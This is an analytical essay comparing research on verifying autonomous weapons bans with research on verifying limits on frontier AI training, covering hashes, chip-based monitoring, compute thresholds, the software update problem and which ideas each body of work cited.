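# From autonomous weapons verification to frontier AI verification: inherited ideas and lessons

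## The two verification problems and the terms they share

In arms control, verification is how the parties to an agreement judge whether the others comply. Since 2013 researchers have studied how states could verify two kinds of agreement about artificial intelligence. A small group of physicists and arms control scholars began with a ban on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without a further human decision. Since 2023 a larger group has worked on how to verify limits on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which developers train and mostly run in data centres. Several of the same tools appear in both bodies of work, including tamper-evident records and hardware inspection. It is less clear how much the later researchers took these ideas from the earlier ones, and how much both groups drew on nuclear arms control and computer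 security.

### What verification has to achieve

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) uses the United Nations definition of verification, which is collecting and analysing information to judge whether a party is meeting its obligations. Computer scientists use the same word for checking that software behaves as its designers expect, and the two senses are easy to confuse when the inspected system runs on software. Only the arms control sense matters for a treaty, because a drone's targeting program can pass every software test and still put its owner in breach.

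Some treaties work without verification. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, point to the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, which states regularly respect even though the bans have no compliance measures. Verification is needed more when a state could gain more by cheating. Altmann (2024) argues in *Verification Is Possible* that if one side might secretly keep banned weapons and use them against a more honest partner, even parties that intended to comply have a reason to hide some of their own.

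The best-known American standard for how good verification must be comes from the diplomat Paul Nitze, in Senate hearings on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the 1987 agreement by which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of ground-launched missiles. *Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister, 2005) reports that he considered verification effective if a state can detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and so deny the other side the benefit. This standard tolerates small breaches but makes speed matter as much as accuracy, since a correct finding that arrives too late is worth little.

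According to *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, a press report of the hearings, Nitze told the senators that no verification regime could rule out some missiles being hidden in the Soviet Union's vast territory. He argued that a secret force large enough to matter would be costly and risky to keep, and that its owners would trust it less each year without flight tests.

The treaty's record shows how the standard works in practice. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles. A later US report listed six violations, including two missiles left at a base after they should have been removed and ten days when Soviet officials refused X-ray scans at a factory gate. Hafemeister, a physicist who had worked on arms control treaties for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, judged none of the six militarily significant. The Soviet Union probably also violated the treaty by not declaring 72 missiles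 involved in arrangements with East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. Inspectors had not found them, and the US government learned of missiles in those countries only when East Germany announced that it was scrapping its own. In 1992 Secretary of State James A. Baker III repeated Nitze's definition to the Senate and added that a verification regime should reveal patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk.

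Mittelsteadt quotes Nitze's standard and adds that even a mechanism that falls short of it can discourage cheating if cheaters cannot be sure of escaping notice. For frontier AI, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, ask for "early and reliable warning signs", where early means before a state has gained any meaningful unauthorised advantage in AI. This is close to Nitze's standard, although the paper cites a 1946 report on atomic energy for the phrase.

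### Who checks whom

The prover is the party showing that it complies, and the verifier is the party or body that checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes both terms from a 1985 computer security paper. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adds an assumption about motive: the prover may gain from breaking the rules but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. This assumption excludes a state that openly abandons the agreement, which verification can do little about beyond alerting the other parties.

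Under the INF Treaty, each superpower was both prover and verifier. Agreements with many members more often assign verification to a treaty organisation, an international body that holds records and carries out inspections, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material. Gubrud and Altmann propose a new body of this kind for autonomous weapons. In the frontier AI proposals, the prover can be a government or a company that answers to its own government. Baker, Kulp and colleagues leave open which institution should verify.

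Verification usually starts from a declaration, in which the prover lists what it has and does. The verifier then has to find out whether the list is correct and whether it is complete. The difference has mattered a great deal in nuclear verification. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recounts that an IAEA system built around declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections.

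### Two drones

Two armed drones can have the same airframe, cameras, computer and missiles even though one is remotely operated and the other is autonomous. The remotely operated drone fires only after a person at a ground station has watched the video, chosen a target and given the command. The autonomous drone's computer compares the camera image with a stored description of a target and fires without a human command. A ban on autonomous weapons would allow the first drone and prohibit the second, but an inspector could not tell them apart by measuring and photographing them.

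The example is realistic. Altmann, a physicist who has worked on disarmament since 1985, writes that the same physical systems could serve in both roles, with only the control software differing. Gubrud and Altmann had already noted that the software difference might be small. If a drone can find, track, identify and rank targets by itself and waits only for a human "go", removing that wait may require no more than a switch.

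A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would have been much easier to check, because bomb bays, wing mounts and guns are visible from outside. Altmann thinks it is too late for such a ban. About 40 countries had armed drones by 2024, and about 30 developed or produced them. So the proposals have had to allow one mode of a machine and ban another, and Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking this afterwards from stored records of each attack.

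They do see one outward sign of a forbidden programme, which is long development and testing under full autonomous control. Militarily potent autonomous weapons would probably need this, and a state would struggle to hide it on a large scale. This seems right for a new kind of swarm built to attack major weapon systems. The sign is less useful for the twin on the airfield, which may need only an addition to its owner's existing software.

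### Two halls of chips

A frontier model is largely a very long list of numbers called weights. Training means making or modifying a model. Chips run the model on data, measure its errors and adjust the weights, repeatedly, for weeks or months. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question.

Suppose two data-centre halls each have ten thousand AI chips of the same type, with the same cooling and power supply. One runs a finished model for paying customers, while the other trains a model that an international agreement forbids. Satellite images can reveal both buildings, and heat and electricity use can show that both are busy, but none of this shows which hall is breaching the agreement. Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe the step from locating a data centre to determining its use as a large leap.

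Inference needs far less communication between chips than training does, as Shavit notes, so a verifier who could measure the traffic inside a data hall might be able to tell which of the two it was running. Baker, Kulp and colleagues consider this distinction useful but too coarse for most of the rules they have in mind, especially since developers may use more and more inference to generate training data. Shavit's own comparison is between two training runs that are even harder to tell apart, one for a socially beneficial model and one for a model meant for criminal misuse. Both need the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data.

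Shavit draws on a nuclear precedent. The same types of centrifuge that enrich uranium for a power station can enrich it for a bomb if the operator runs them for longer and in a different configuration, and states built an inspection system around that fact. But an inspector can measure uranium's enrichment from a sample. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues more generally that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm independently, and that AI has no equivalent that would expose a harmful system before it does harm. Research into the inner workings of neural networks has not yet produced evidence that experts would universally accept.

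Frontier AI is in one respect easier to verify than autonomous weapons. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months in buildings that are difficult to hide, whereas a drone attack can be over in seconds and happen almost anywhere. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, but that detailed rules on mobile devices in sensitive domains such as weapons face severe political challenges.

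However, Nitze's standard is harder to meet for a training run than the size of the buildings suggests. A few hidden missiles out of nearly two thousand may not be militarily significant, but a single forbidden training run could be the whole violation. Shavit warns that once a run is finished, its owner can copy the weights undetectably and use the model on consumer hardware.

### Compute thresholds

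An agreement also has to say which models it forbids. The simplest rule is a compute threshold, a limit on the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. The total is roughly

*C* = *N* × *R* × *u* × *t*

where *N* is the number of chips, *R* the peak number of operations each can perform per second, *u* the share of that peak it reaches in practice, and *t* the training time in seconds. Wasil and colleagues put the largest training runs of 2024 at about 10²⁵ operations. Ten thousand chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, working at 40 per cent of it, would get there in about 29 days.

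The threshold stands in for capability, which is what states worry about. Training compute has been a good indicator of what a model can do, but Shavit concedes that extrapolations from it do not reliably predict particular capabilities. Baker adds that better algorithms can lower the compute a dangerous model needs, so the parties would have to revise the threshold. They cannot set it very low, because a rule that covered as few as tens of AI chips would also cover consumer hardware. Baker, Kulp and colleagues estimate that 100 high-end gaming processors have the computing power of 33 specialised AI chips of the same period.

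### Hashes and commitments

In both problems, the prover has records that it does not want to show yet, or at all. The usual tool is a hash, a short code that a public mathematical function computes from any piece of data. Mittelsteadt fed the King James text of Genesis, 39,808 words long, into a common function called SHA-256 and got a string of 64 characters. The same text always gives the same string. Changing a single letter gives a completely different string, and there is no practical way to recover the text from the string.

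Suppose Maria wants to prove to Tom on Friday that she predicted the winner of a football match on Monday, without telling him her prediction before the game. On Monday she writes down her prediction, adds a long run of random letters, computes the hash of the whole text and sends Tom only the hash. On Friday she sends him the prediction and the letters. Tom runs the same hash function, and if his result matches Monday's hash, he knows that she has not changed her text. Monday's hash is a commitment, which binds Maria to something she may reveal later. The random letters prevent Tom from discovering her prediction on Monday by hashing each of the limited number of likely results and seeing which one matches.

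In symbols, the prover picks a random string *r*, joins it to the message *m* and hands over *c* = *H*(*r*, *m*), where *H* is the hash function. To cheat, the prover would need a different message that gives the same *c*. Such pairs must exist, because SHA-256 has far more possible inputs than its 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, but finding any pair by brute-force search takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts. A flaw in the function could make the search faster. Mittelsteadt considers such a flaw extremely unlikely in the best functions, but notes that some earlier officially backed functions turned out to have serious weaknesses, and recommends contingency plans.

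Gubrud and Altmann use a hash to seal the stored record of an attack, and Shavit uses one to fix a snapshot of a model's weights. In each scheme, the prover keeps the data and the verifier holds only the hash. The hash commits the prover to the data but doesn't show that the data is genuine. A state could commit to a staged video, for example, so the verifier needs a separate reason to trust the camera or chip that produced the data.

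### The two literatures by date

- 2013: Gubrud and Altmann, writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, propose sealed records of attacks and a treaty organisation to inspect them.
- 2019: The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW) publishes a four-page overview for policy makers. iPRAW's *Verifying LAWS Regulation* (2019), whose title uses the UN abbreviation for lethal autonomous weapon systems, covers challenges and possible solutions but does not design a regime.
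- 2020: Miles Brundage and colleagues, in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, survey ways for AI developers to make claims that outsiders can check. Brundage is also an author of both 2025 reports below.
- 2021: Mittelsteadt proposes limited inspections of software and chips in military systems, with hashes to reveal later changes.
- 2022: Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth, in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, consider which military uses of AI states might agree to limit.
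- 2023: Shavit designs a system for monitoring large training runs through the chips that carry them out.
- 2023: Baker, in closely related work, asks which difficulties of AI verification nuclear arms control has already managed.
- April 2024: Altmann restates the 2013 scheme for autonomous weapons and calls for tests of it.
- August 2024: Wasil and colleagues list ten methods for finding unauthorised training and data centres, from satellite images to reporting by the chips themselves, with ways to evade them.
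- November 2024: Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access to data centres can often replace technology that is not yet ready. The paper appeared as an online preprint in June 2025.
- July 2025: Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, based on chips, attached devices and people.
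- July 2025: Harack and colleagues propose, as one scheme, narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and a jointly verified data centre for confidential checks.
- June 2026: *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* returns to military AI and calls on AI researchers to take a leading part in arms control.

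## What counts as an inherited idea, and what the citations show

In 2013, Gubrud and Altmann proposed sealed records of attacks by armed drones. Ten years later, Shavit proposed sealed records of AI training. The dates don't show whether Shavit, or anyone else in the later group, took the idea from the earlier paper.

Two ideas can resemble each other even if neither was inherited from the other. In parallel invention, two groups face the same problem and reach the same answer separately. With a common ancestor, both groups take the answer from an older field, just as the French and Spanish words for "hand", *main* and *mano*, both come from Latin rather than from each other. For AI verification, that older field could be nuclear and chemical arms control, or computer security.

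### Three tests

It is reasonable to call an idea inherited if it passes at least one of these tests:

- Citation: the later work cites the earlier one for that particular idea.
- People: someone who knew the earlier work took part in the later work and carried the idea across.
- Detail: the two mechanisms match in details that a common source would not explain.

The best evidence that an idea was inherited is a citation for that specific idea. A missing citation is much weaker evidence that it was not, because authors do not cite everything they have read. People who worked in both fields could have carried an idea from one to the other, but working in both does not show that they did.

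Matching details can mislead, as a case from within the frontier AI work shows. Shavit and Baker both calculate how many chips inspectors would have to examine to catch a forbidden training run. Suppose that *M* chips out of a total of *N* took part in the run. A chip picked at random is innocent with probability 1 − *M*/*N*, and *n* such chips are all innocent with probability (1 − *M*/*N*)ⁿ. To catch at least one guilty chip with probability *p*, the inspectors need

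*n* = log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *M*/*N*)

With 10,000 guilty chips among 2.5 billion and *p* at 90 per cent, inspectors would have to examine about 580,000 chips. Shavit's formula is the same, except that it also allows for guilty chips that happen to have stored no evidence. Baker confirms the borrowing in a footnote, which calls the formula a slight variant of Shavit's. The similarity alone would not be enough to show borrowing, because anyone with a course in probability could derive the formula.

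### A blog post and its two readers

The documented chain from the weapons work starts with a 2014 blog post about the 2013 paper. That year, government experts met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has been the main forum for such talks since. In the post, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud (2014) conceded that the 2013 paper had "not received wide recognition". The post, which Altmann co-signed, was meant to keep people from concluding that a ban would be desirable but impossible to verify.

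Gubrud begins with what he calls "a common remark" that inspectors would have to examine software as well as hardware, and that states would never allow it. He answers that states should instead verify human control over each use of force. They would keep their own sealed records and give a treaty organisation only digital signatures of them.

Mittelsteadt cites this post twice, first for the statement that people often dismiss inspections of military systems as too difficult to be worthwhile, and then for the statement that many experts think verification requires full access to a system's software. Both points come from the part of the post that describes the problem. Mittelsteadt does not mention Gubrud's solution, and writes that few practical mechanisms exist. A reader who knew the post only from these two endnotes would think Gubrud was sceptical about verification.

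The citation test shows that the problem passed from Gubrud to Mittelsteadt, but gives no sign that the solution did. Mittelsteadt recommends hashes and Gubrud's post describes something very similar, but Mittelsteadt would hash a weapon's code to reveal later changes to it, whereas Gubrud would seal the record of an event. For hashing itself, Mittelsteadt cites guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and other computing sources.

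Harack and colleagues cite the 2013 paper directly for the idea that a state can commit to its data now and reveal them much later, and again for judging from logs whether the use of a weapon complied with the rules. They also build on it, asking whether a device on a mission of several months could store enough data and suggesting how a state could send its commitments early without revealing how many devices it operates, so this is inheritance by any standard. They describe the regulation of mobile AI-enabled devices such as weapons as "the most explored subfield of AI verification" and credit more than a decade of research on autonomous weapons.

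However, these citations are in the part of the report that deals with weapons. Harack and colleagues also propose delayed checks for data centres, where a verifier would examine what a model had done only after an agreed interval, but there they cite Shavit and no weapons work. The two passages are clearly related, since the weapons passage refers readers to the one on data centres. In both contexts, Harack and colleagues also describe a prover showing its compliance "at a time and place of their choosing". It is unclear from the report which application they thought of first.

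Some ideas have moved from frontier AI verification to weapons verification. The tools that Harack and colleagues consider for weapons include chips that work only with a licence and hardware that can show which model a device has loaded. Both adapt mechanisms that they describe elsewhere for data centres. In 2025, borrowing in this direction was at least as visible as the reverse.

### What each work cites

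The later authors also drew on other writing about military AI. Bonnie Docherty (2020) set out possible elements of a treaty on killer robots for Human Rights Watch, and Thomas Reinhold (2022) wrote a book chapter on arms control for AI. Matthijs Maas (2019) drew lessons for military AI from nuclear weapons. Ronald Arkin and colleagues (2019) produced a roadmap of options for autonomous weapons. Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen (2017), in a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), studied the legal reviews that states carry out before they adopt a new weapon.

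| Later work | Weapons or military AI work cited | What the citation is for |
|---|---|---|
| Mittelsteadt | Gubrud | The view that inspection is too difficult and needs full access to software |
| Shavit | Docherty; Reinhold; Mittelsteadt | Whether AI arms control is feasible and desirable in general |
| Shavit | Scharre and Lamberth | The importance of verification to AI arms control |
| Baker | Maas; Scharre and Lamberth | Earlier uses of nuclear arms control as a case study for AI |
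| Wasil and colleagues | None | None |
| Harack and colleagues | Gubrud and Altmann | Committing to data now and revealing them later; judging weapon use from logs |
| Harack and colleagues | iPRAW | The difficulty of demonstrating human control; concerns about logs that a state reveals later |
| Harack and colleagues | Arkin and colleagues | Showing that a device's AI cannot reach certain functions, such as firing |
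| Harack and colleagues | Scharre and Lamberth; Boulanin and Verbruggen | The software update problem: a state can change a device after it has passed inspection |
| Harack and colleagues | Mittelsteadt | Identifying running software from the radiation that a device gives off |

None of the works in the table published before 2025 cites the 2013 paper. Shavit's four references are all in one sentence of a review of related work. One of them is to Mittelsteadt, so Shavit knew of a report that recommends hashes for arms control, but did not cite it for hashes. Shavit credits computer scientists for technical ideas. The assumption that a prover will cheat only if it can still appear compliant comes from a 2007 cryptography paper on "covert adversaries". The method for matching a model to the record of its training builds on Proof-of-Learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues published in 2021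 to show that someone had carried out the training they claimed.

Baker mentions autonomous weapons but does not use the literature on verifying them. One of the paper's two sample rules would require developers to train large models for autonomous weapons in ways that reduce unintended behaviour. Baker treats this as a rule about training, which inspectors would check through chips in data centres, and so does not discuss what the weapon does in the field. Wasil and colleagues list autonomous weapons among the dangers of advanced AI but cite nothing on how to verify a ban on them.

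### The people who connect the two groups

Neither Gubrud nor Altmann is an author of any of the frontier AI papers in the table. Two other people link the groups. One is Miles Brundage, whom Mittelsteadt thanks, among others, for "invaluable input, numerous read-throughs, and time", and whom Shavit thanks for feedback. Brundage also co-wrote both 2025 reports.

The other is Boulanin of SIPRI, who had written on military AI for years and is an author of the report by Harack and colleagues. His link to weapons is more direct, because the report cites his work with Verbruggen for the software update problem. But the report lists its authors in roughly descending order of contribution, and Boulanin is 21st of 27, while Brundage is fifth. Authorship also does not imply agreement with every claim in the report.

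Ties within the frontier AI group are much closer. Shavit and Baker thank each other. Wasil and colleagues credit Baker with suggesting that inspectors regularly interview a developer's employees. Aaron Scher, who wrote the 2024 paper on mechanisms with Thiergart, also co-wrote the report by Harack and colleagues. An idea that one of these people had would soon have reached the rest, but an idea from the weapons group had few ways to reach them.

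The acknowledgements also show connections that a reference list can leave out. Mittelsteadt and Shavit both received comments from Brundage, but neither cites *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, the 2020 survey he led, even though it has an appendix on exactly their subject.

### The 2020 appendix on arms control

Appendix IV of the survey presents arms control as a special case of regulation. Inside a country, a government can force companies to obey. No such authority stands above states, so they mostly rely on reciprocity: if one side breaks the agreement, it can expect the others to build the weapon too. According to the appendix, arms control is more likely to succeed in four conditions:

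- There is a clear line between permitted and prohibited weapons.
- The weapon seems more horrible than it is useful.
- States can tell whether the others are complying.
- The agreement needs only a few states to work.

AI does badly on some of these. The technology is widely available, nearly all of it has civilian uses, and the line between acceptable and unacceptable applications is hard to draw. The appendix says compliance is at least as hard to verify in military settings as in civilian ones. It therefore predicts that broad bans on military AI will fail, but says that prohibitions on specific applications could succeed if states had the means to verify them.

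The appendix treats autonomous weapons as a special case. It gives three arguments for restricting them: machines will not understand the moral context of killing in the foreseeable future, the technology of 2020 could comply with international law only in isolated settings such as undersea, and the weapons might spread easily. It sets these against the mutual distrust of the great powers, each of which fears that the others will build such weapons if it does not.

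The next part of the argument is that hardware is "uniquely governable, at least in principle". A chip can perform only a finite and known number of operations per second, and a factory has to make each one from physical materials that inspectors can count and track. Ideas, data, code and finished models, by contrast, cost almost nothing to copy. The appendix describes a hypothetical bottleneck in the manufacture of autonomous weapons that inspectors could watch, but says it is unclear what such verification would look like. A footnote calls the discussion exploratory, and another suggests limiting the range, payload or endurance of AI-enabled weapons instead.

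This is probably the closest the two subjects came to each other before 2025. The appendix argues for inspecting hardware while discussing autonomous weapons, and three years later Shavit designed a system around chips, with Brundage among the commenters. By the people test, the general argument could well have passed from the appendix to Shavit's design.

There are two reasons for caution. The survey's contributors drafted separate parts of it according to their expertise, so the appendix may not be Brundage's own work. Shavit also traces the interest in computing power to two other papers, an early one by Tim Hwang (2018), which predates the appendix, and one then in preparation by Girish Sastry, Brundage and others on what makes computing power a useful lever for governments. The appendix itself inherited nothing visible from Gubrud and Altmann. Its references on autonomous weapons are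 about law, ethics and human control, and do not include their 2013 paper. Harack and colleagues do cite the appendix, for the idea of checking a weapon's limits through its hardware suppliers.

### Nuclear and chemical treaties as a rival source

The two bodies of work propose very similar institutions. Gubrud lists declarations of existing weapons, national laws to implement the treaty, an international organisation, routine inspections of facilities, inquiries into suspicious events, and national intelligence to detect anything large. Most of this list would suit a treaty on data centres with little change. But the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also has its own organisation, declarations, routine inspections and inspections on suspicion. The nuclear system that Baker describes also relies on declarations and inspections, with national intelligence agencies supplying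 tips about secret sites. If both bodies of work drew on earlier arms control, they would overlap in this way, so the overlap is no evidence that the frontier AI researchers borrowed from the weapons group.

Baker looked to nuclear arms control because it has more than 50 years of international verification and over a dozen agreements that require it. Other fields had produced only two major agreements of this kind since the Second World War, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the now abandoned treaty on conventional forces in Europe. The proposals for autonomous weapons verification had no such record of success or failure to study, because no state had ever tried them. This may be the simplest explanation for why so few people cited them.

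Shavit uses the IAEA as the main precedent and adds the random missile inspections that Russia accepted from the United States under the START treaties. Wasil and colleagues looked at agreements in other fields and tried to find a precedent for each of their methods. Their term for monitoring that a state can do without the other side's permission, "national technical means", comes from the US–Soviet arms talks of the 1970s. Other precedents come from well outside arms control. For whistleblowers, they cite the US financial regulator, which paid $83 million to three people who had reported Merrill Lynch. For energy monitoring, they cite economists who compared China's electricity use with its official growth figures.

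People from the nuclear field also contributed to work on AI verification. Baker thanks John Carlson for feedback and cites three of his publications on nuclear safeguards. Yanliang Pan, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, is the eighth author of the report by Harack and colleagues. Even when they discuss autonomous weapons, Harack and colleagues draw on nuclear sources for ways to inspect a weapon without exposing its design. They cite equipment that inspectors used under the INF Treaty and a 2016 proposal for comparing warheads without revealing their contents.

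So nuclear and chemical arms control explains the ideas about institutions and inspections better than inheritance from the weapons group does, but it explains much less about software. Baker notes that verifying AI may require inspectors to catch a violation with limited access to code, chips or models, and finds no obvious analogue in nuclear arms control. The weapons group had been working on this problem since 2013, so real inheritance is most likely here.

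Computer security is the obvious alternative source. Mittelsteadt and Shavit both took their tools directly from it, and engineers were already publishing designs for "tamper evident" processors in 2010. Gubrud said in 2014 that the cryptography behind sealed and time-stamped records was simple and well understood. If he was right, a later author with some training in computer security could have thought of such records without seeing the 2013 paper.

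## Why inspecting software does not settle compliance

The most direct way to check a ban on autonomous weapons would be to let inspectors read the weapons' software. Gubrud and Altmann dismissed this in 2013. They wrote that verifying the absence of an autonomous option in software was "virtually impossible", and that states would find the attempt far too intrusive, but they said little about why it would be impossible. Altmann gave a fuller version of the argument in 2024. It has four premises:

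- The same weapon can attack under remote control or under the control of its own computer.
- Only the control software separates the two modes.
- Armed forces will not let inspectors read that software.
- Even if they did, and the inspectors found no autonomous mode, the owner could quickly upload a version that had one.

If weapons differ only in their software, inspectors have to read that software. If armed forces refuse access, the inspectors learn nothing, and even if they agree, the inspectors learn only what the weapon could do on the day of the visit. Either way, no one can confirm in advance that the weapon will not attack autonomously.

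This conclusion applies only to confirming compliance in advance. A state might still be able to show after an attack that a person had ordered it, and Gubrud and Altmann proposed sealed records for this purpose.

### What the hardware gives away

The premise about hardware has exceptions. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, points out that armies lose drones in large numbers and that investigators can take the wrecks apart. Kallenborn argues that the lack of any means of receiving commands is strong evidence that a recovered drone operated autonomously, and that the lack of an AI chip is strong evidence that it could not have. The first inference needs some care, because a drone that flies to coordinates a person entered before launch doesn't need a receiver either.

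These clues help least with a drone that has both a radio link and a capable computer. Gubrud noted in 2014 that a cockpit or a link to an operator does not show that a weapon cannot act alone. Permitted drones may well carry the hardware needed for autonomy. In Kallenborn's example, a person selects the target, but the drone has AI chips for the machine vision it uses to steer itself on the last stretch of its flight. So the premise fails for some weapons but holds for those most useful to someone trying to cheat.

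States could also avoid the problem by banning something visible. In CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states worried about swarms of small antipersonnel drones could ban all small armed drones, whatever their software. Several Cold War treaties likewise limited or banned whole classes of missiles, because a rule against putting nuclear warheads on them would have been harder to verify. The drawback is that states also give up weapons they don't object to.

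### Where the deciding software is

Only software seems to separate the two modes, but that software need not be in the drone. Harack and colleagues point out that an automated system elsewhere could send the signal to fire. An inspector who read every line of the drone's code would find nothing wrong, because the drone fires only on an outside command. Harack and colleagues think a rule against onboard control would still restrict such a weapon, because the weapon would have to stay in contact with its base, which is hard to guarantee for some systems. But inspectors would also have to examine the ground station and whatever can send commands to it.

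They might not understand what they read. Gubrud warned that even clearly written and well-documented software can be very hard to interpret, and that an owner may obscure or encrypt it on purpose. Mittelsteadt groups the obstacles under three words:

- Complexity: the code in a modern weapon is long, and machine learning makes it worse, because the training process adjusts the program for performance without any regard for whether a person can follow it.
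- Invisibility: AI leaves no outward mark when it runs, and no standard set of parts gives it away. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) still describes it as "comparatively invisible".
- Secrecy: states and companies guard their algorithms, and have good reason not to reveal even which of their systems use AI.

The premise that armed forces will refuse inspection to protect their secrets is a political prediction, and it could be wrong. Scharre and Lamberth note that states have accepted intrusive inspections before, and that future techniques might check how a program behaves without exposing its contents. Mittelsteadt also tries to weaken the premise, by asking states to reveal much less.

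### Mittelsteadt's drone

A weapon consists of subsystems for sensing, communication, navigation, targeting and firing, often with separate algorithms, and an operating system that coordinates them. Mittelsteadt thinks inspection looks hopeless mainly because people treat the weapon as one block, in which an AI could hide anywhere in the code and inspectors would have to see all of it. Mittelsteadt compares the weapon to an iPhone, where Apple would be much more willing to show inspectors the code of its flashlight application than that of the whole phone.

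Suppose a treaty requires a person to order every shot a drone fires. The parties agree to make the subsystem that releases weapons a verification zone, which inspectors may examine in full. The fuel management system has no part in the decision to fire, so the owner may declare it a quarantine zone and keep it closed. The owner may do the same with the operating system, which states would be especially unwilling to show. In return, inspectors assume that every quarantine zone contains AI, whether or not it does.

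The inspector first checks that the weapons release contains no AI, then traces where its instructions can come from. If an instruction to fire can come from a quarantine zone, the inspector cannot certify the drone, because an AI in that zone might have sent the instruction. If instructions can come only from another open zone that is free of AI, the inspector keeps tracing them back until they lead to a human source.

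A verification checkpoint makes the tracing easier. It is an interface that every instruction to the weapons release must pass through, and it blocks any instruction from an unauthorised source. Its code could be short and simple, so the inspector would only need to understand the checkpoint, not the whole drone. Designers could also leave out any physical connection between two zones, so that no instruction can cross. Mittelsteadt also describes a mixed version, the "centaur checkpoint", which would accept target coordinates from a navigation AI but block any instruction to fire from that AI.

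Mittelsteadt admits several limits. Many existing weapons are too interconnected to divide up like this and were not designed with checkpoints. Sending every instruction through one point may slow the weapon down. Opening part of the software increases the risk of cyberattack. States would also have to trust the technical choices and want the agreement enough to accept the drawbacks. Mittelsteadt therefore expects the changes to come gradually, as states develop new weapons, and notes that in 2021 the United States was still carrying out what the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 required.

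Mittelsteadt does not discuss two further problems. On most computers, the operating system can read and alter the memory of the programs it runs, so a checkpoint that is only software would depend on an operating system that the inspector has agreed not to examine. Physical separation therefore looks much safer. The second problem is that the inspector can establish that the instruction to fire came over the link from the ground station, but not whether a person or another computer sent it, unless the open zone extends to the operator's console.

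The centaur checkpoint could show that a person gave the final order, but Gubrud and Altmann's proposal also requires the commander to have enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment. A drone might pass the inspection and still break this rule if its AI supplies the coordinates and a person presses the button.

Harack and colleagues consider an idea close to Mittelsteadt's, in which a neutral party studies a weapon's hardware design to confirm that its AI has no access to the firing mechanism. Inspectors would have to repeat the check in some way for every device of the same class, and would probably learn things unrelated to the agreement. Harack and colleagues think states are unlikely to accept this. So zones reduce what a state has to reveal, perhaps by a lot, but do not remove the objection.

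### The software update problem

Even a perfect inspection becomes out of date when the software changes, which Harack and colleagues call the software update problem. Mittelsteadt wrote in 2021 that inspections offer certainty only in the very short term, because an owner could change the software immediately afterwards. Scharre and Lamberth made the same point a year later. They noted that a state that wants to break a nuclear agreement after the inspectors leave has to build missiles or enrichment plants, whereas a state that wants autonomous weapons could update a whole fleet quickly. They concluded that unless states can overcome this problem, inspections will remain a "weak solution" even where states are willing to allow them.

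Mittelsteadt's main remedy is for the inspector to keep a hash of the approved code and compare it with a new hash at the next visit. A device on the weapon could also hash the code at intervals and broadcast the result, though Mittelsteadt calls this device theoretical.

An inspector who finds a hash mismatch learns that the code has changed but not how. The change could be a new attack mode or a repair to the fuel gauge. Harack and colleagues note that software updates are common and can be frequent, so honest states would often produce mismatches, and each one would require another inspection. The hash also has to come from the code that is actually running, because a cheating state might have the device hash a stored copy of the approved program while running a different one.

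Mittelsteadt's other proposal is to monitor the faint radiation that electronic devices give off as they work, which avoids the need to read code. A sensor on the drone could learn the patterns that the approved software produces and report any it does not recognise. Research with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency, used nearly the same method to look for malicious software and detected it more than 99 per cent of the time. But those researchers were looking for intruders, whereas here the device's owner would be the one trying to fool the sensor. Mittelsteadt adds that ageing circuits change the radiation, that power lines and radar jamming might disturb the measurement, and that a model that keeps learning in use might alter its own pattern.

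A more drastic solution is to prevent updates altogether. Harack and colleagues describe hardware that could only ever run one approved model. They consider this highly speculative, and it would stop the owner from making ordinary improvements, which they call a major technical and political issue. Overall, they judge that only speculative methods exist for proving both that a model complies and that it is the one inside a weapon. They suggest, very roughly, that several years of focused work might produce the necessary hardware.

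The premise about replacement is the strongest of the four. A state can decide to show its software, and better design can reduce how much it has to show, but no one has yet demonstrated a way to keep an inspection of a weapon's software valid afterwards.

### Models that nobody can read

A frontier model is harder to inspect than a drone's control program. A programmer reading conventional code might find the line that releases a weapon when a target score passes a certain value, but no line in a model contains its ability to help design a nerve agent. That ability depends on a very large number of weights together, and an inspector with a complete copy of them would mostly see numbers. Harack and colleagues mention direct inspection of weights as one kind of evaluation, but warn that attempts to uncover hidden abilities may fail while researchers lack a clear understanding of how a model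 works internally.

So inspectors would have to test the model, and they would then face what Harack and colleagues call the asymmetric burden of proof for negative claims. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, just as it could prove that it has nuclear weapons by detonating one. But to show that it lacks a capability, it can only offer a lot of evidence of various kinds and hope that the others find it convincing.

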